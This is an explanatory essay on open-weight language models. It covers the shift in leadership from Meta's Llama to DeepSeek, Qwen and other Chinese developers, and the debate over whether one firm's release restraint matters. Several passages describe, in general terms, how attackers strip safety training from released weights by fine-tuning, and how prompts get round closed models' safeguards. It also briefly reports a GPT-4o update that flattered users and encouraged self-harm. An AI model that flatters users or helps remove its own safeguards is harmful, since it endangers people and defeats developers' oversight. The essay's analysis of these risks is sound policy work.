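# How the Lead in Open-Weight AI Passed from Llama to DeepSeek and Qwen, and What One Firm's Restraint Still Changes

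## What open-weight release is and why it cannot be undone

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends mostly on its weights, a very long list of numbers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, even if the developer doesn't publish the data and code behind them. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's own service, such as a chatbot website. Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, once supplied the leading open-weight models under the name Llama. Chinese model families (each a developer's line of related models in several sizes) now lead, including Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the firm DeepSeek.

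### Weights and what people do with them

To train a model, a developer sets up a network with arbitrary starting weights, feeds it an enormous quantity of text, and runs an automatic procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's predictions. The finished weights are stored in large files that can be copied like any others. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, has 744 billion parameters (for practical purposes, weights), and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, according to an essay by Stephen Pimentel for Blaze Media (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by a large international group of experts, puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Anyone who downloads the weights gets the trained model without paying that cost.

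A person who has the files can run the model on their own hardware or on a rented server. The largest models need a lot of computing power, so not everyone who can download them can run them. A user can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on additional data to do a particular job better, or compress it to fit a smaller machine. If they then publish the changed version, it is a derivative, which is a model made by further training or adapting someone else's released weights.

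Developers can also build on existing work through distillation, which means training one model to imitate the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. This requires only the outputs, so they can distill a closed model as long as its owner lets people query it. Withholding weights therefore does not by itself stop others from using a model to train their own.

Companies can give people access to a model without publishing its weights. Some offer the model only inside an application. Others let outside software send it requests, or let customers fine-tune a copy that stays on the company's machines. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts the critical boundary at the point where the weights become public, because the developer no longer operates the model after that.

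### Open weights are not open source

Journalists and companies often use "open source" for any model that people can download. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, uses the term more strictly. Under version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, everyone must be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it, with or without changes. The developer must also provide the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

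Most well-known downloadable models fail this test. Meta's Llama, for example, has a restrictive licence and comes without its training code. Pimentel compares open source to a published cookbook and open weights to a frozen dinner with the ingredients printed on the box. Some developers do release open-source models, such as the American institute Ai2 with OLMo, but Pimentel says those models rank near the bottom on capability.

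The missing data and code matter a great deal to a scientist who wants to trace the source of a model's biases, but much less to someone who wants to misuse the model, because the weights are enough to run and retrain it. For questions of risk, the relevant distinction is between open-weight and closed models. How strict the licence is makes little difference, because someone who intends a crime is unlikely to obey the terms of use.

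### What the developer gives up

Two releases by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, show the difference. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI could not withdraw this model in the same way, because users were downloading it over three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing their copies. OpenAI's *gpt oss model card*, published with the model, warned that determined attackers could train away the model's refusals and that OpenAI would then be unable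 to add protections or revoke access.

Every request to a closed model passes through computers that the developer controls, so the developer can watch for patterns of abuse, ban a user, add a filter when someone finds a way around the model's safeguards, and, as a last resort, switch the model off. When people run downloaded weights themselves, their requests never reach the developer, and the developer loses all of these controls. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, and many responsible users will run it, but a user who doesn't want it can leave it out.

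A developer keeps some influence after release. Many people run open-weight models on hosting companies' servers, and those companies know which models they host, so the developer may be able to arrange some monitoring with them. Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops a fair number of casual wrongdoers but not a motivated person who kept a copy or finds one elsewhere. The developer can also release a corrected version, but the old one keeps working, and users switch only if they choose to.

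A released model keeps whatever protections the developer trained into its weights. The most common is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but it is easy to remove. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), written by the research organisation Concordia AI with Z.AI, reviews experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training. An attacker can get the model to write these examples with the right prompt. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals unintentionally. "Unlearning" methods, which try to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, have done little better. Researchers broke leading ones by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

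Retraining a model to remove its safeguards takes skill, but once one capable team has done it and published the derivative, an ordinary user needs only to download it. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is a stronger safeguard, because an attacker cannot uncover what the model never learned. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this approach resisted harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. But results vary with the filtering method, a user can supply the missing information in a prompt, and nobody has worked out how to remove skill at attacking computer systems while keeping skill at defending them. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard,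 so the realistic goal is to make undoing it burdensome.

The safeguards on closed models can also fail. Users find prompts that get around them, and where a company lets customers fine-tune a closed model, researchers have used that access to weaken its refusals. But the company can respond to a failure once it learns of it. Keeping a model closed also preserves the choice to open it later, whereas a developer cannot take back a model once it has released the weights.

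### What users gain

The benefits of open release come from the same loss of control. A hospital or bank can run a model on its own machines without sending patient records or client files to an outside company. It can also use the model where the internet connection is poor or where the law requires data to stay on the premises. People can adapt the model to purposes that a large company would never get round to, such as a language with few speakers or a narrow kind of legal drafting.

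Cost is another attraction. Users pay only for computing, and several companies can compete to host the same model. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, compared costs in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). One long test run cost about $85 with either of two closed models from the American developer Anthropic, against an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, which reflect commercial strategy as well as openness, but a gap that large helps explain why firms adopt open-weight models.

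Irreversibility has a benefit. A provider can alter or retire a closed model that another company has built a product on, but weights on the company's own disk stay as they are. Scientists need this stability even more, since they cannot repeat an experiment on a model that no longer exists.

Open weights also help researchers in other ways. Some research on how models work internally, including much of the research on making them safe, requires direct access to the weights. Some studies also need a model without its safety filters. A social scientist simulating how people behave online, for instance, has to let the simulated people be rude. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adds a political benefit. When only a few companies hold capable models, those companies decide for everyone what a model may say, and open weights spread that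 decision more widely. According to the paper, the benefits also have limits. Many scientific questions can't be answered with weights but no training data, and developers of open models usually lack the records of user conversations that closed developers use to improve theirs. Free weights also don't loosen the hold of the few companies that supply the chips.

### How developers and researchers judge a release

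Many large developers have published safety frameworks that set out in advance how they will decide such matters. In its framework, a developer names dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and says what it will do when a model reaches one. The commitments usually take an if-then form. For example, if tests show that a model could substantially help someone build a biological weapon, the developer will offer it only to verified users or not release it at all. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, listed twelve developers with such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. As Zhang notes, whether developers would honour these commitments under commercial pressure is largely untested.

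An open-weight developer's framework cannot rely on many of the usual responses to a crossed threshold, such as checking users' identities or filtering a model's answers, because these work only while the developer runs the model. Most of the remaining options apply before release: cleaning the training data, letting a limited group use the model first, or keeping the weights back. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that open-weight developers set their thresholds at a lower level of capability than closed developers do, and test what a well-funded attacker could get out of a model by retraining it.

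But a dangerous capability in a new model does not automatically mean that releasing it makes the world more dangerous. The same help may already be available elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues, whose authors include staff of Meta and Hugging Face, built their 2024 paper around this point. Their term is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. To estimate it, they ask an analyst to work through six steps:

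1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers had long had tools for the job and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made such pictures far easier to produce and plausible defences were hard to find. The judgement about software flaws was made in February 2024, when models were much weaker, and they expected such answers to change as capabilities grew. They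 also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six had not measured how much risk open models added, so they don't show whether it is small or large.

Marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose five firms in turn each release a model that is slightly more useful to a criminal than the one before. Each firm can truthfully report a small marginal risk, yet the fifth model may be far more dangerous than anything that existed before the first. Bengio and colleagues warn of this accumulation. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge other limits of their method, which covers only known kinds of harm and offers no way to weigh a release's marginal risk against its benefits.

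The baseline also changes over time, so it is useful to measure the lag, which is the number of months between when a closed model first reaches a level of ability and when an open-weight model first does. For example, if a closed model first solves half the problems on a programming test in January and an open-weight model first does so in September, the lag is eight months. The lag depends on the test and the level, and on a chemistry test it could be three months or fifteen. AISI regards the lag in hacking ability as preparation time, in which network defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

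Suppose a firm finishes a model whose weights it planned to release, finds in testing that the model would give attackers real help, and withholds the weights. This is release restraint, a term that also covers delaying or limiting a release because of risk. A strong reason for restraint is that released weights cannot be recalled. The reasons against it are that users forgo the model's benefits, a firm that holds back alone faces competitive pressure, and another developer may soon publish something similar. If rivals release comparable weights, what does one firm's restraint change?

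## How the lead passed from Llama to DeepSeek, Qwen and others

In early 2023 Meta supplied most of the strong open-weight models, and other developers built on them. Within two years Chinese firms had released better ones, and by late 2026 at least half a dozen companies were publishing very large models. The table lists the main releases up to August 2025. Apache 2.0 and MIT are standard software licences that let anyone use, change and sell a work with few conditions.

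| Release | Model and developer | Parameters of the largest version | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama 1, Meta | 65 billion | Research only |
| July 2023 | Llama 2, Meta | 70 billion | Meta's own, commercial use with limits |
| September 2023 | Mistral 7B, Mistral | 7 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B, Mistral | 47 billion (13 billion active) | Apache 2.0 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1, Meta | 405 billion | Meta's own |
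| September 2024 | Qwen2.5, Alibaba | 72 billion | Apache 2.0 for most sizes |
| December 2024 | V3, DeepSeek | 671 billion (37 billion active) | DeepSeek's own |
| January 2025 | R1, DeepSeek | 671 billion (37 billion active) | MIT |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick, Meta | 400 billion (17 billion active) | Meta's own |
| April 2025 | Qwen3, Alibaba | 235 billion (22 billion active) | Apache 2.0 |
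| July 2025 | Kimi K2, Moonshot AI | 1 trillion (32 billion active) | Modified MIT |
| July 2025 | GLM-4.5, Z.AI | 355 billion (32 billion active) | MIT |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI | 117 billion (5 billion active) | Apache 2.0 |

### Llama and Mistral, 2023 to mid-2024

Meta sent the weights of the first Llama only to researchers who applied for them, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept circulating, and academics and hobbyists soon published derivatives. A Stanford group spent less than $600 turning the smallest Llama model into a chatbot called Alpaca by training it on answers from one of OpenAI's closed models.

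Meta allowed commercial use of Llama 2, but companies that already had more than 700 million monthly users needed its permission, and nobody could use Llama's outputs to improve a rival language model. Meta said in its Llama 2 paper that it was delaying the 34-billion-parameter version because it had not had time to test it sufficiently for harmful behaviour. It never released that version, though it published a programming model of the same size a month later. This was an early case of release restraint, but a mild one, because the larger 70-billion-parameter version was already available.

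After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, many Chinese developers built their first language models on Meta's Llama and its design, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025).

Meta's first serious rival in open weights was Mistral, a Paris company two of whose founders had worked on the first Llama. Mistral reported that its 7-billion-parameter model beat the 13-billion Llama 2, and that its Mixtral model matched or beat the 70-billion Llama 2 on most tests. Both came with a looser licence than Meta's. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of who makes and uses open models, describes a period after ChatGPT's launch when Europe led in adoption, entirely because of these two models.

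Meta regained the lead in 2024. It released Llama 3 in April, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 in July, which added a 405-billion version. The 405-billion version was the first open-weight model that Meta presented as a match for the best closed ones. Meta also relaxed its licence to let developers train other models on Llama's outputs if they put "Llama" in the new model's name. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in a letter published with the release that openness cost Meta little because selling access to models was not its business. Lambert and Brand attribute the wide uptake of Llama 3 to its licence and range of sizes. Meta's share of new derivatives peaked that August.

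### Qwen2.5, DeepSeek V3 and R1

The change began with smaller models. In September 2024 Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company, released Qwen2.5 in seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Developers could use much the same tools with a model for a phone as with one for a server. Lambert and Brand call this release pivotal, because developers who had been adapting Llama and Mistral models increasingly adapted Qwen instead. Meinhardt and colleagues note that Alibaba still attached stricter terms to the 3-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions.

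The lead in capability passed three months later. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, released V3 on 26 December 2024. According to Lambert and Brand, V3 was the first Chinese open model to rank above the best American one on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, a design that reduces the computation needed to run a large model. An ordinary, or dense, model such as Llama 3.1 uses all its parameters for every token, which is a word or a piece of one. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of smaller networks called experts. A small component called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores, and the model adds up their results. In V3, each of these layers has 256 experts, from which the router selects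 eight, and one further expert that handles every token. Only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters are active for each token, so it needs roughly a tenth as much computation per token as the 405-billion-parameter Llama. The machine still has to hold all the experts in memory, because the router may select different ones for the next token.

Mistral had already used this design in Mixtral, with eight experts per layer. DeepSeek divided the work among many more, smaller experts, and Meinhardt and colleagues describe its version as particularly effective. They connect the design's popularity in China with American export controls, which had kept the most powerful chips from Chinese firms since October 2022. DeepSeek reported that renting the chips for V3's final training run would have cost about $5.6 million. That figure left out the research, the failed experiments and the staff, though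 many newspapers took it for the cost of the whole model.

DeepSeek followed with R1 on 20 January 2025. It had trained V3 further to reason through a problem at length before answering, as OpenAI's closed model o1 had done since September 2024. OpenAI had kept its method secret, but DeepSeek published its own, which relied on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earns a reward.

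DeepSeek's researchers started with an experimental version, R1-Zero, and with problems whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics and coding. For each problem the model wrote a group of attempts. The program gave each attempt a reward, *r*, for a correct answer, with a further reward for the right format. The training procedure then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

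advantage = (*r* − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes four attempts, and the one correct attempt earns 1 while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then adjusts the weights to make the steps in the correct attempt more likely and the steps in the wrong ones less likely. Nobody has to write worked solutions or judge the reasoning, and because the attempts are compared with each other, there is no need for a second large network to estimate how well an attempt should do.

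Over thousands of rounds, the model began to write longer solutions and go back over its mistakes. Its success rate on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from about 16 per cent to over 70 per cent. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. So for R1 itself, DeepSeek started with a few thousand readable worked examples, then applied the reinforcement learning, and finished with training on writing and other general tasks.

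Investors reacted a week after the release, when Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, suffered the largest one-day loss of value in American stock market history. Developers had a more practical reason to take notice, since the MIT licence let them do almost anything with R1, including training other models on its outputs, which is known as distillation. DeepSeek itself trained six smaller models this way, four built on Qwen2.5 and two on Llama 3. Meinhardt and colleagues observe that users chose V3 and R1 because they were free to adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough, rather than because they were the best models for every purpose.

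### Llama 4, Qwen3 and the summer of 2025

Meta responded on 5 April 2025 with Llama 4, its first family of models to use a mixture-of-experts design. It released the weights of Scout (109 billion parameters) and Maverick, and described a third model, Behemoth (about 2 trillion parameters), which was still in training.

The reception was poor. Meta announced a score for Maverick that would have placed it second on Arena. The announcement disclosed that the score belonged to an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, but the public could not download that version. Arena's operators complained that Meta had not followed the policy as they understood it. When they tested the version Meta had released, it placed 32nd. Anonymous posts also accused Meta of training on test questions. Meta denied this and said users were getting uneven results because hosting companies had set the models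 up incorrectly.

Alibaba released Qwen3 on 28 April with eight models, ranging from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, all under Apache 2.0. Each could answer at once or reason step by step first. The family had grown to 66 models by the time Lambert and Brand counted.

Other Chinese firms followed within weeks, and the Chinese lead soon no longer depended on one or two companies. MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, released M1 in June. Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models at the end of that month. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K2 in July, and Z.AI released GLM-4.5 later the same month. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) records that people widely described Kimi K2 as another DeepSeek moment. Companies that had only built applications, such as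 the food-delivery firm Meituan and the phone maker Xiaomi, began to train and release their own models.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August, were its first open-weight language models since 2019. *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, an article by Lambert in the newsletter Interconnects, reports that the larger one nearly regained the lead for the United States on a widely used index of test results. By the end of the year it was slightly behind MiniMax's next model, M2. The American chip maker Nvidia also expanded its Nemotron family of open models, and Nemotron 3 Super had many users for its size in early 2026. Neither company's models replaced Llama as the ones most developers adapted.

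### Why Meta lost the lead

Meta had already lost the lead when Llama 4 came out. DeepSeek's V3 had overtaken Meta's best model more than three months earlier, and Meta's share of new derivatives had been falling since the previous summer. Llama 4 can therefore explain only why Meta failed to recover the lead.

The most obvious reason for the change is that Chinese developers made better models. In Interconnects, Lambert treats this as the main reason for their adoption, ahead of licences, sizes and documentation. Benchmarks show the difference in quality, but ranking it above the other factors is his judgement. This explanation also leaves open why Meta's models fell behind.

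Meta announced Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model, but never released it, so it had no open model of that size to set against DeepSeek's. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed Behemoth because engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a release. That explanation is credible but less certain than the fact that Meta did not release the model, which is a matter of record. Whether Behemoth would have changed developers' minds is conjecture, since few of them could have afforded to run it.

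One explanation for Meta's loss of users is that Llama 4 had no small models. The smallest had 109 billion parameters. Meta advertised that it would fit on a single data-centre chip once compressed, but such a chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. The smallest Qwen3 model could run on a phone. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. Meta had served the users of these models well with Llama 3 but offered them nothing new in Llama 4. Of all the explanations for the loss of users, this one has the best support in the data, although nobody has surveyed developers to find out why they switched. It doesn't explain DeepSeek's success, which came from a few very large models.

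Alibaba released open models more often than Meta did. It released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, Qwen3 in April 2025, improved versions of Qwen3 in July and Qwen3.5 in February 2026. Meta published some research models after April 2025, but for sixteen months it released no open successor to Llama 4. By the start of 2026, Interconnects was describing Llama as a family that Meta neither updated nor supported. The effect of Alibaba's more frequent releases is hard to separate from that of quality, because each Qwen release was also an improvement.

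Meta's licence terms were stricter than Apache 2.0 or MIT. Besides the limit on very large companies, the Llama 4 licence withheld rights from people and firms based in the European Union, because the models could process images as well as text. Lawyers at a European company therefore had good reason to prefer Qwen3. But Llama 3's licence had similar limits when Meta was in the lead, and Lambert and Brand list it among the reasons for that model's success. Qwen2.5 also gained ground while some of its versions carried restrictions. Licences probably made it easier to leave Llama once an equally good model was available, but it is conjecture that they started the move.

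Meta's reorganisation came after it had lost the lead. In June 2025 it invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. It recruited researchers from rivals at very high salaries, and in October it cut about 600 jobs elsewhere in its AI work. All this is well documented. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, traced the reorganisation to Llama 4. He told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different tests to get better results, and that Zuckerberg had then lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun was well placed to know, but he did not run the Llama team, and he had just left after disagreements about the direction of Meta's research.

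The New York Times reported in July 2025 that the new division's leaders had also discussed dropping Behemoth in favour of a closed model. Later that month Zuckerberg wrote that very advanced AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be careful about what it released openly. A year earlier he had argued that openness made AI safer. Outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from concern about risk and how much from Meta's wish to keep a costly model to itself.

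Some causes had nothing to do with Meta. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that Chinese government support was a substantial factor in the growth of open-weight models, though not the only one. They also say that Chinese firms competed with each other, and each permissive release put pressure on other firms to match it. Releasing open weights also gave start-ups that were little known abroad a quick way to earn a reputation.

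### Meta in 2026

Meta Superintelligence Labs released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 and kept it closed. For four months Meta, once closely associated with open weights, had no current open model.

Meta then partly reversed course. In August it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model, and said it planned to release those of its flagship, Muse Spark 1.2. *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* (Lv, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg published another open letter around this time, "The Future is Open". In it, he complained that American restrictions on data and training put domestic developers at a disadvantage, and argued that banning foreign open models would not solve the problem.

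On 15 October, Meta released the open-weight flagship it had promised. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post about the model from the makers of its training software, confirms in its title that this is the promised flagship. Meta gave the released model additional safety training, so it differs from the closed one. The licence is again Meta's own, and it lets many developers, but not all, use the model commercially for free. Meta claimed first place only among American open models.

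### Alibaba's open and closed models

While Meta was closing its models, Alibaba was already releasing most of the Qwen family openly and selling its most capable models, labeled Max, only as a service. The small open models brought in developers, some of whom would later pay for a Max model or for space on Alibaba's cloud.

In early March 2026 Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical head, announced that he was leaving. He had been the team's best-known representative among developers abroad, and many of them worried that Alibaba would keep more of its models closed. Press reports linked his departure to a reorganisation of the team, but he gave no reason in his announcement.

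Alibaba's next releases only partly bore out the fear, because it opened some models and kept another closed. On 3 August it launched Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, as TechNode's *Alibaba launches next-gen Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026) reported. Ten days later it published the weights. According to Lv, this was the first time it had opened a Max model. On 16 November it launched Qwen4-Max, which is the same size, and kept the weights closed. The Chinese business outlet 钛媒体 reported in *阿里正式发布Qwen4* that small and medium-sized Qwen4 models would follow with open weights. One of them, with 35 billion parameters and 3 billion active, came out in early December under Apache 2.0, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

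Qwen4-Max was not clearly stronger than its rivals' open models. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) cites Alibaba's own charts, which show the model just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on one programming test but scoring 48.5 on another, where the open Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2. Alibaba sells access to the model through its cloud, so it plausibly kept the model closed for commercial reasons, though this is conjecture.

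### The other leaders by December 2026

DeepSeek released the final version of V4 Pro on 13 August, the day Alibaba opened Qwen3.8. The final version scored 62.7 on DeepSWE, a programming test, against 12.8 for the preview. On 10 September DeepSeek (2026) introduced V4.1-Flash, with 552 billion parameters, and reported that it outperformed V4 Pro at about a third of the size. DeepSeek published the new model's weights under the MIT licence. From 14 September the company redirected requests for V4 Pro to V4.1-Flash until a V4.1 Pro was ready, but anyone who preferred V4 Pro could keep running its downloaded weights.

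Moonshot AI had moved to still larger models. It released Kimi K3 in the summer and followed it with K3.1 Pro, available as a service on 23 October and as weights on 4 November. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active. The state newspaper People's Daily, in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), calls it the largest open model in the world. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights would fill about 1.4 terabytes, far more memory than any home computer has.

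K3.1 Pro's licence looks more like Llama's than DeepSeek's. A company that sells the model as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot, and very large products must display the model's name. These terms keep the biggest hosting companies from undercutting Moonshot with its own model.

Two other Chinese developers were near the top. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro in September, and Z.AI followed its GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3, whose weights it published only after a delay.

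In Europe, Mistral returned to the competition with Mistral Large 4, which has about 1 trillion parameters, 52 billion of them active. It opened a preview on 6 October, promising the weights by the end of the month, and published them on 29 October. Three weeks of extra training in between raised the model's scores in programming and cyber defence, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Like Moonshot, Mistral requires anyone who wants to sell the model as a service to obtain a separate licence. Mistral promoted it as the best open-weight model for coding. But on a broader index of ability, it claimed only the highest score among Western open models and acknowledged that Chinese ones were ahead, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

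On 4 December TechNode reported that DeepSeek had set safety conditions for releasing the weights of its most capable models. DeepSeek, which had done the most to make open-weight flagship models normal, was now reserving the right to withhold the weights of one.

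## Three views of what one firm's restraint is worth

If DeepSeek one day withholds a flagship model because of risk, Moonshot, Z.AI or another developer may publish equally capable weights a few months later. Any firm considering restraint now faces that prospect, and people disagree about what withholding a model would achieve. The replacement view is that it changes little, because someone else will soon supply an equivalent. The preparation view is that it still gives defenders time to prepare. The influence view is that a firm that holds back alone does harm, because users and influence shift to developers with weaker safeguards.

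Most writers on the subject discuss what governments should allow or what the whole industry should do, so applying their arguments to a single firm takes some care. Many also accept parts of more than one view, and Zuckerberg has drawn on all three in about two years.

### The replacement view

Zuckerberg's letter of July 2024, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", is the best-known statement of this view. He argued that closing American models, as some people wanted, would not keep them from China, because foreign spies could easily steal weights that fit on a thumb drive. He also argued from marginal risk, saying people should compare the help a model gives a criminal with what the criminal could find through a search engine.

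Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026, that developers copy each other's innovations within months. He concluded that withholding capabilities is not the long-term answer to the dangers they pose.

Two months earlier, the US Commerce Department had cut off worldwide access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's most capable closed models, because it feared they could be used for hacking. The Transformer opinion article *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* (2026) accepted that the danger was real but argued that an export control works only on something that exists in one place. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed one of AISI's simulated attacks in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.7-Code in the week of the ban, and Z.AI published those of GLM-5.2 a few days later.

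The replacement view has four premises:

1. Several developers can build models of about the same ability, and at least one of them will publish its weights.
2. Anyone who can't get one model, including a criminal, can switch to another at little cost.
3. The right measure of a release's harm is its marginal risk.
4. Wide access doesn't favour attackers, because defenders can use the same models and have more computing power to run them on.

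If rivals will publish and users can switch, a firm that withholds its weights prevents very little harm, and its own users lose a model they could have adapted. The premise about defenders addresses a further worry, that such models are dangerous no matter who releases them. Zuckerberg defends the premise by imagining a superhuman hacking system. If only one person had it, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had it, people would use it to find and fix the weaknesses in their own systems. He points out that widely used open-source software has become more secure because many people look for its flaws.

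Z.AI has made the same case for its own models. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said an open world needs "an open shield" and claimed its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, some in the core of the Linux operating system.

The evidence for replacement is weaker than the June episode suggests. When AISI tested GLM-5.2, it performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, before the large jump in hacking ability that AISI saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. An attacker who wanted Mythos that week could not have got an equivalent model from Z.AI, even though Transformer called the Chinese models comparable to the ones the government had blocked.

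Marginal-risk reasoning also supports the view less than its holders sometimes assume, because it compares a release only with models and tools that already exist. When a firm would be the first to publish weights at a new level of ability, a rival's expected later release doesn't make the marginal risk small today.

### The preparation view

In 2025 the policy researcher Helen Toner set out a broader version of AISI's idea of preparation time in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was answering a proposal to stop dangerous AI from spreading by tracking advanced chips, locking down weights and building in safeguards. Alexandr Wang, who joined Meta a few months later, was one of the proposal's three authors.

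Toner observes that training the best model of the day costs more every year, but the cost of matching a given level of ability falls quickly once a model has reached it. She therefore distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, meaning the best models at any date, from those aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Training frontier models takes enormous computing clusters, which governments can track. A fixed capability gets cheaper until no one can control it, and Toner says the hardware needed often shrinks from a world-class cluster to a good gaming chip in only a couple of years.

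She compares this with a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few mines and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University compares AI with real nuclear controls, which took a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Those controls were enforceable partly because bombs depend on enriched uranium, a physically scarce material with no equivalent in AI.

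Toner concludes that trying to prevent the spread of a capability forever would be both oppressive and futile. But she doesn't think the argument can stop there, since the dangerous capability would still be on its way. She proposes making the most of what she calls an adaptation buffer. This is the limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI but attackers can't yet do it. In simple terms:

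adaptation buffer = date of wide availability − date of clear warning

The buffer can be longer than the lag. Suppose tests in January show that closed models will soon be able to guide a novice through making a known virus. A closed model can do it in April, and an open-weight model can in December. The lag is eight months, but the buffer is eleven, because the warning came three months before the closed model could do it.

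Toner gives two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can keep new models private for a while, which postpones wide availability, or researchers can get better at forecasting, which gives earlier warning. So even a firm whose restraint delays nothing can help by testing its models and publishing the results. Toner thought the buffer for biological weapons had already begun when she wrote, because OpenAI had announced that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats.

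What people do during the buffer determines its value. Toner's examples include:

- teaching the operators of power and water systems what kinds of attack to expect
- building the best models' skills into defensive software before attackers have them
- screening orders for synthetic DNA
- developing vaccines that work against whole families of viruses
- stockpiling protective equipment.

She offers these as illustrations and says she is not an expert in either field. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already made a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They expected controls on who has advanced AI to block good uses and to get harder to maintain as more developers became able to build it, so they wanted societies to reduce the harm done at any given level of spread.

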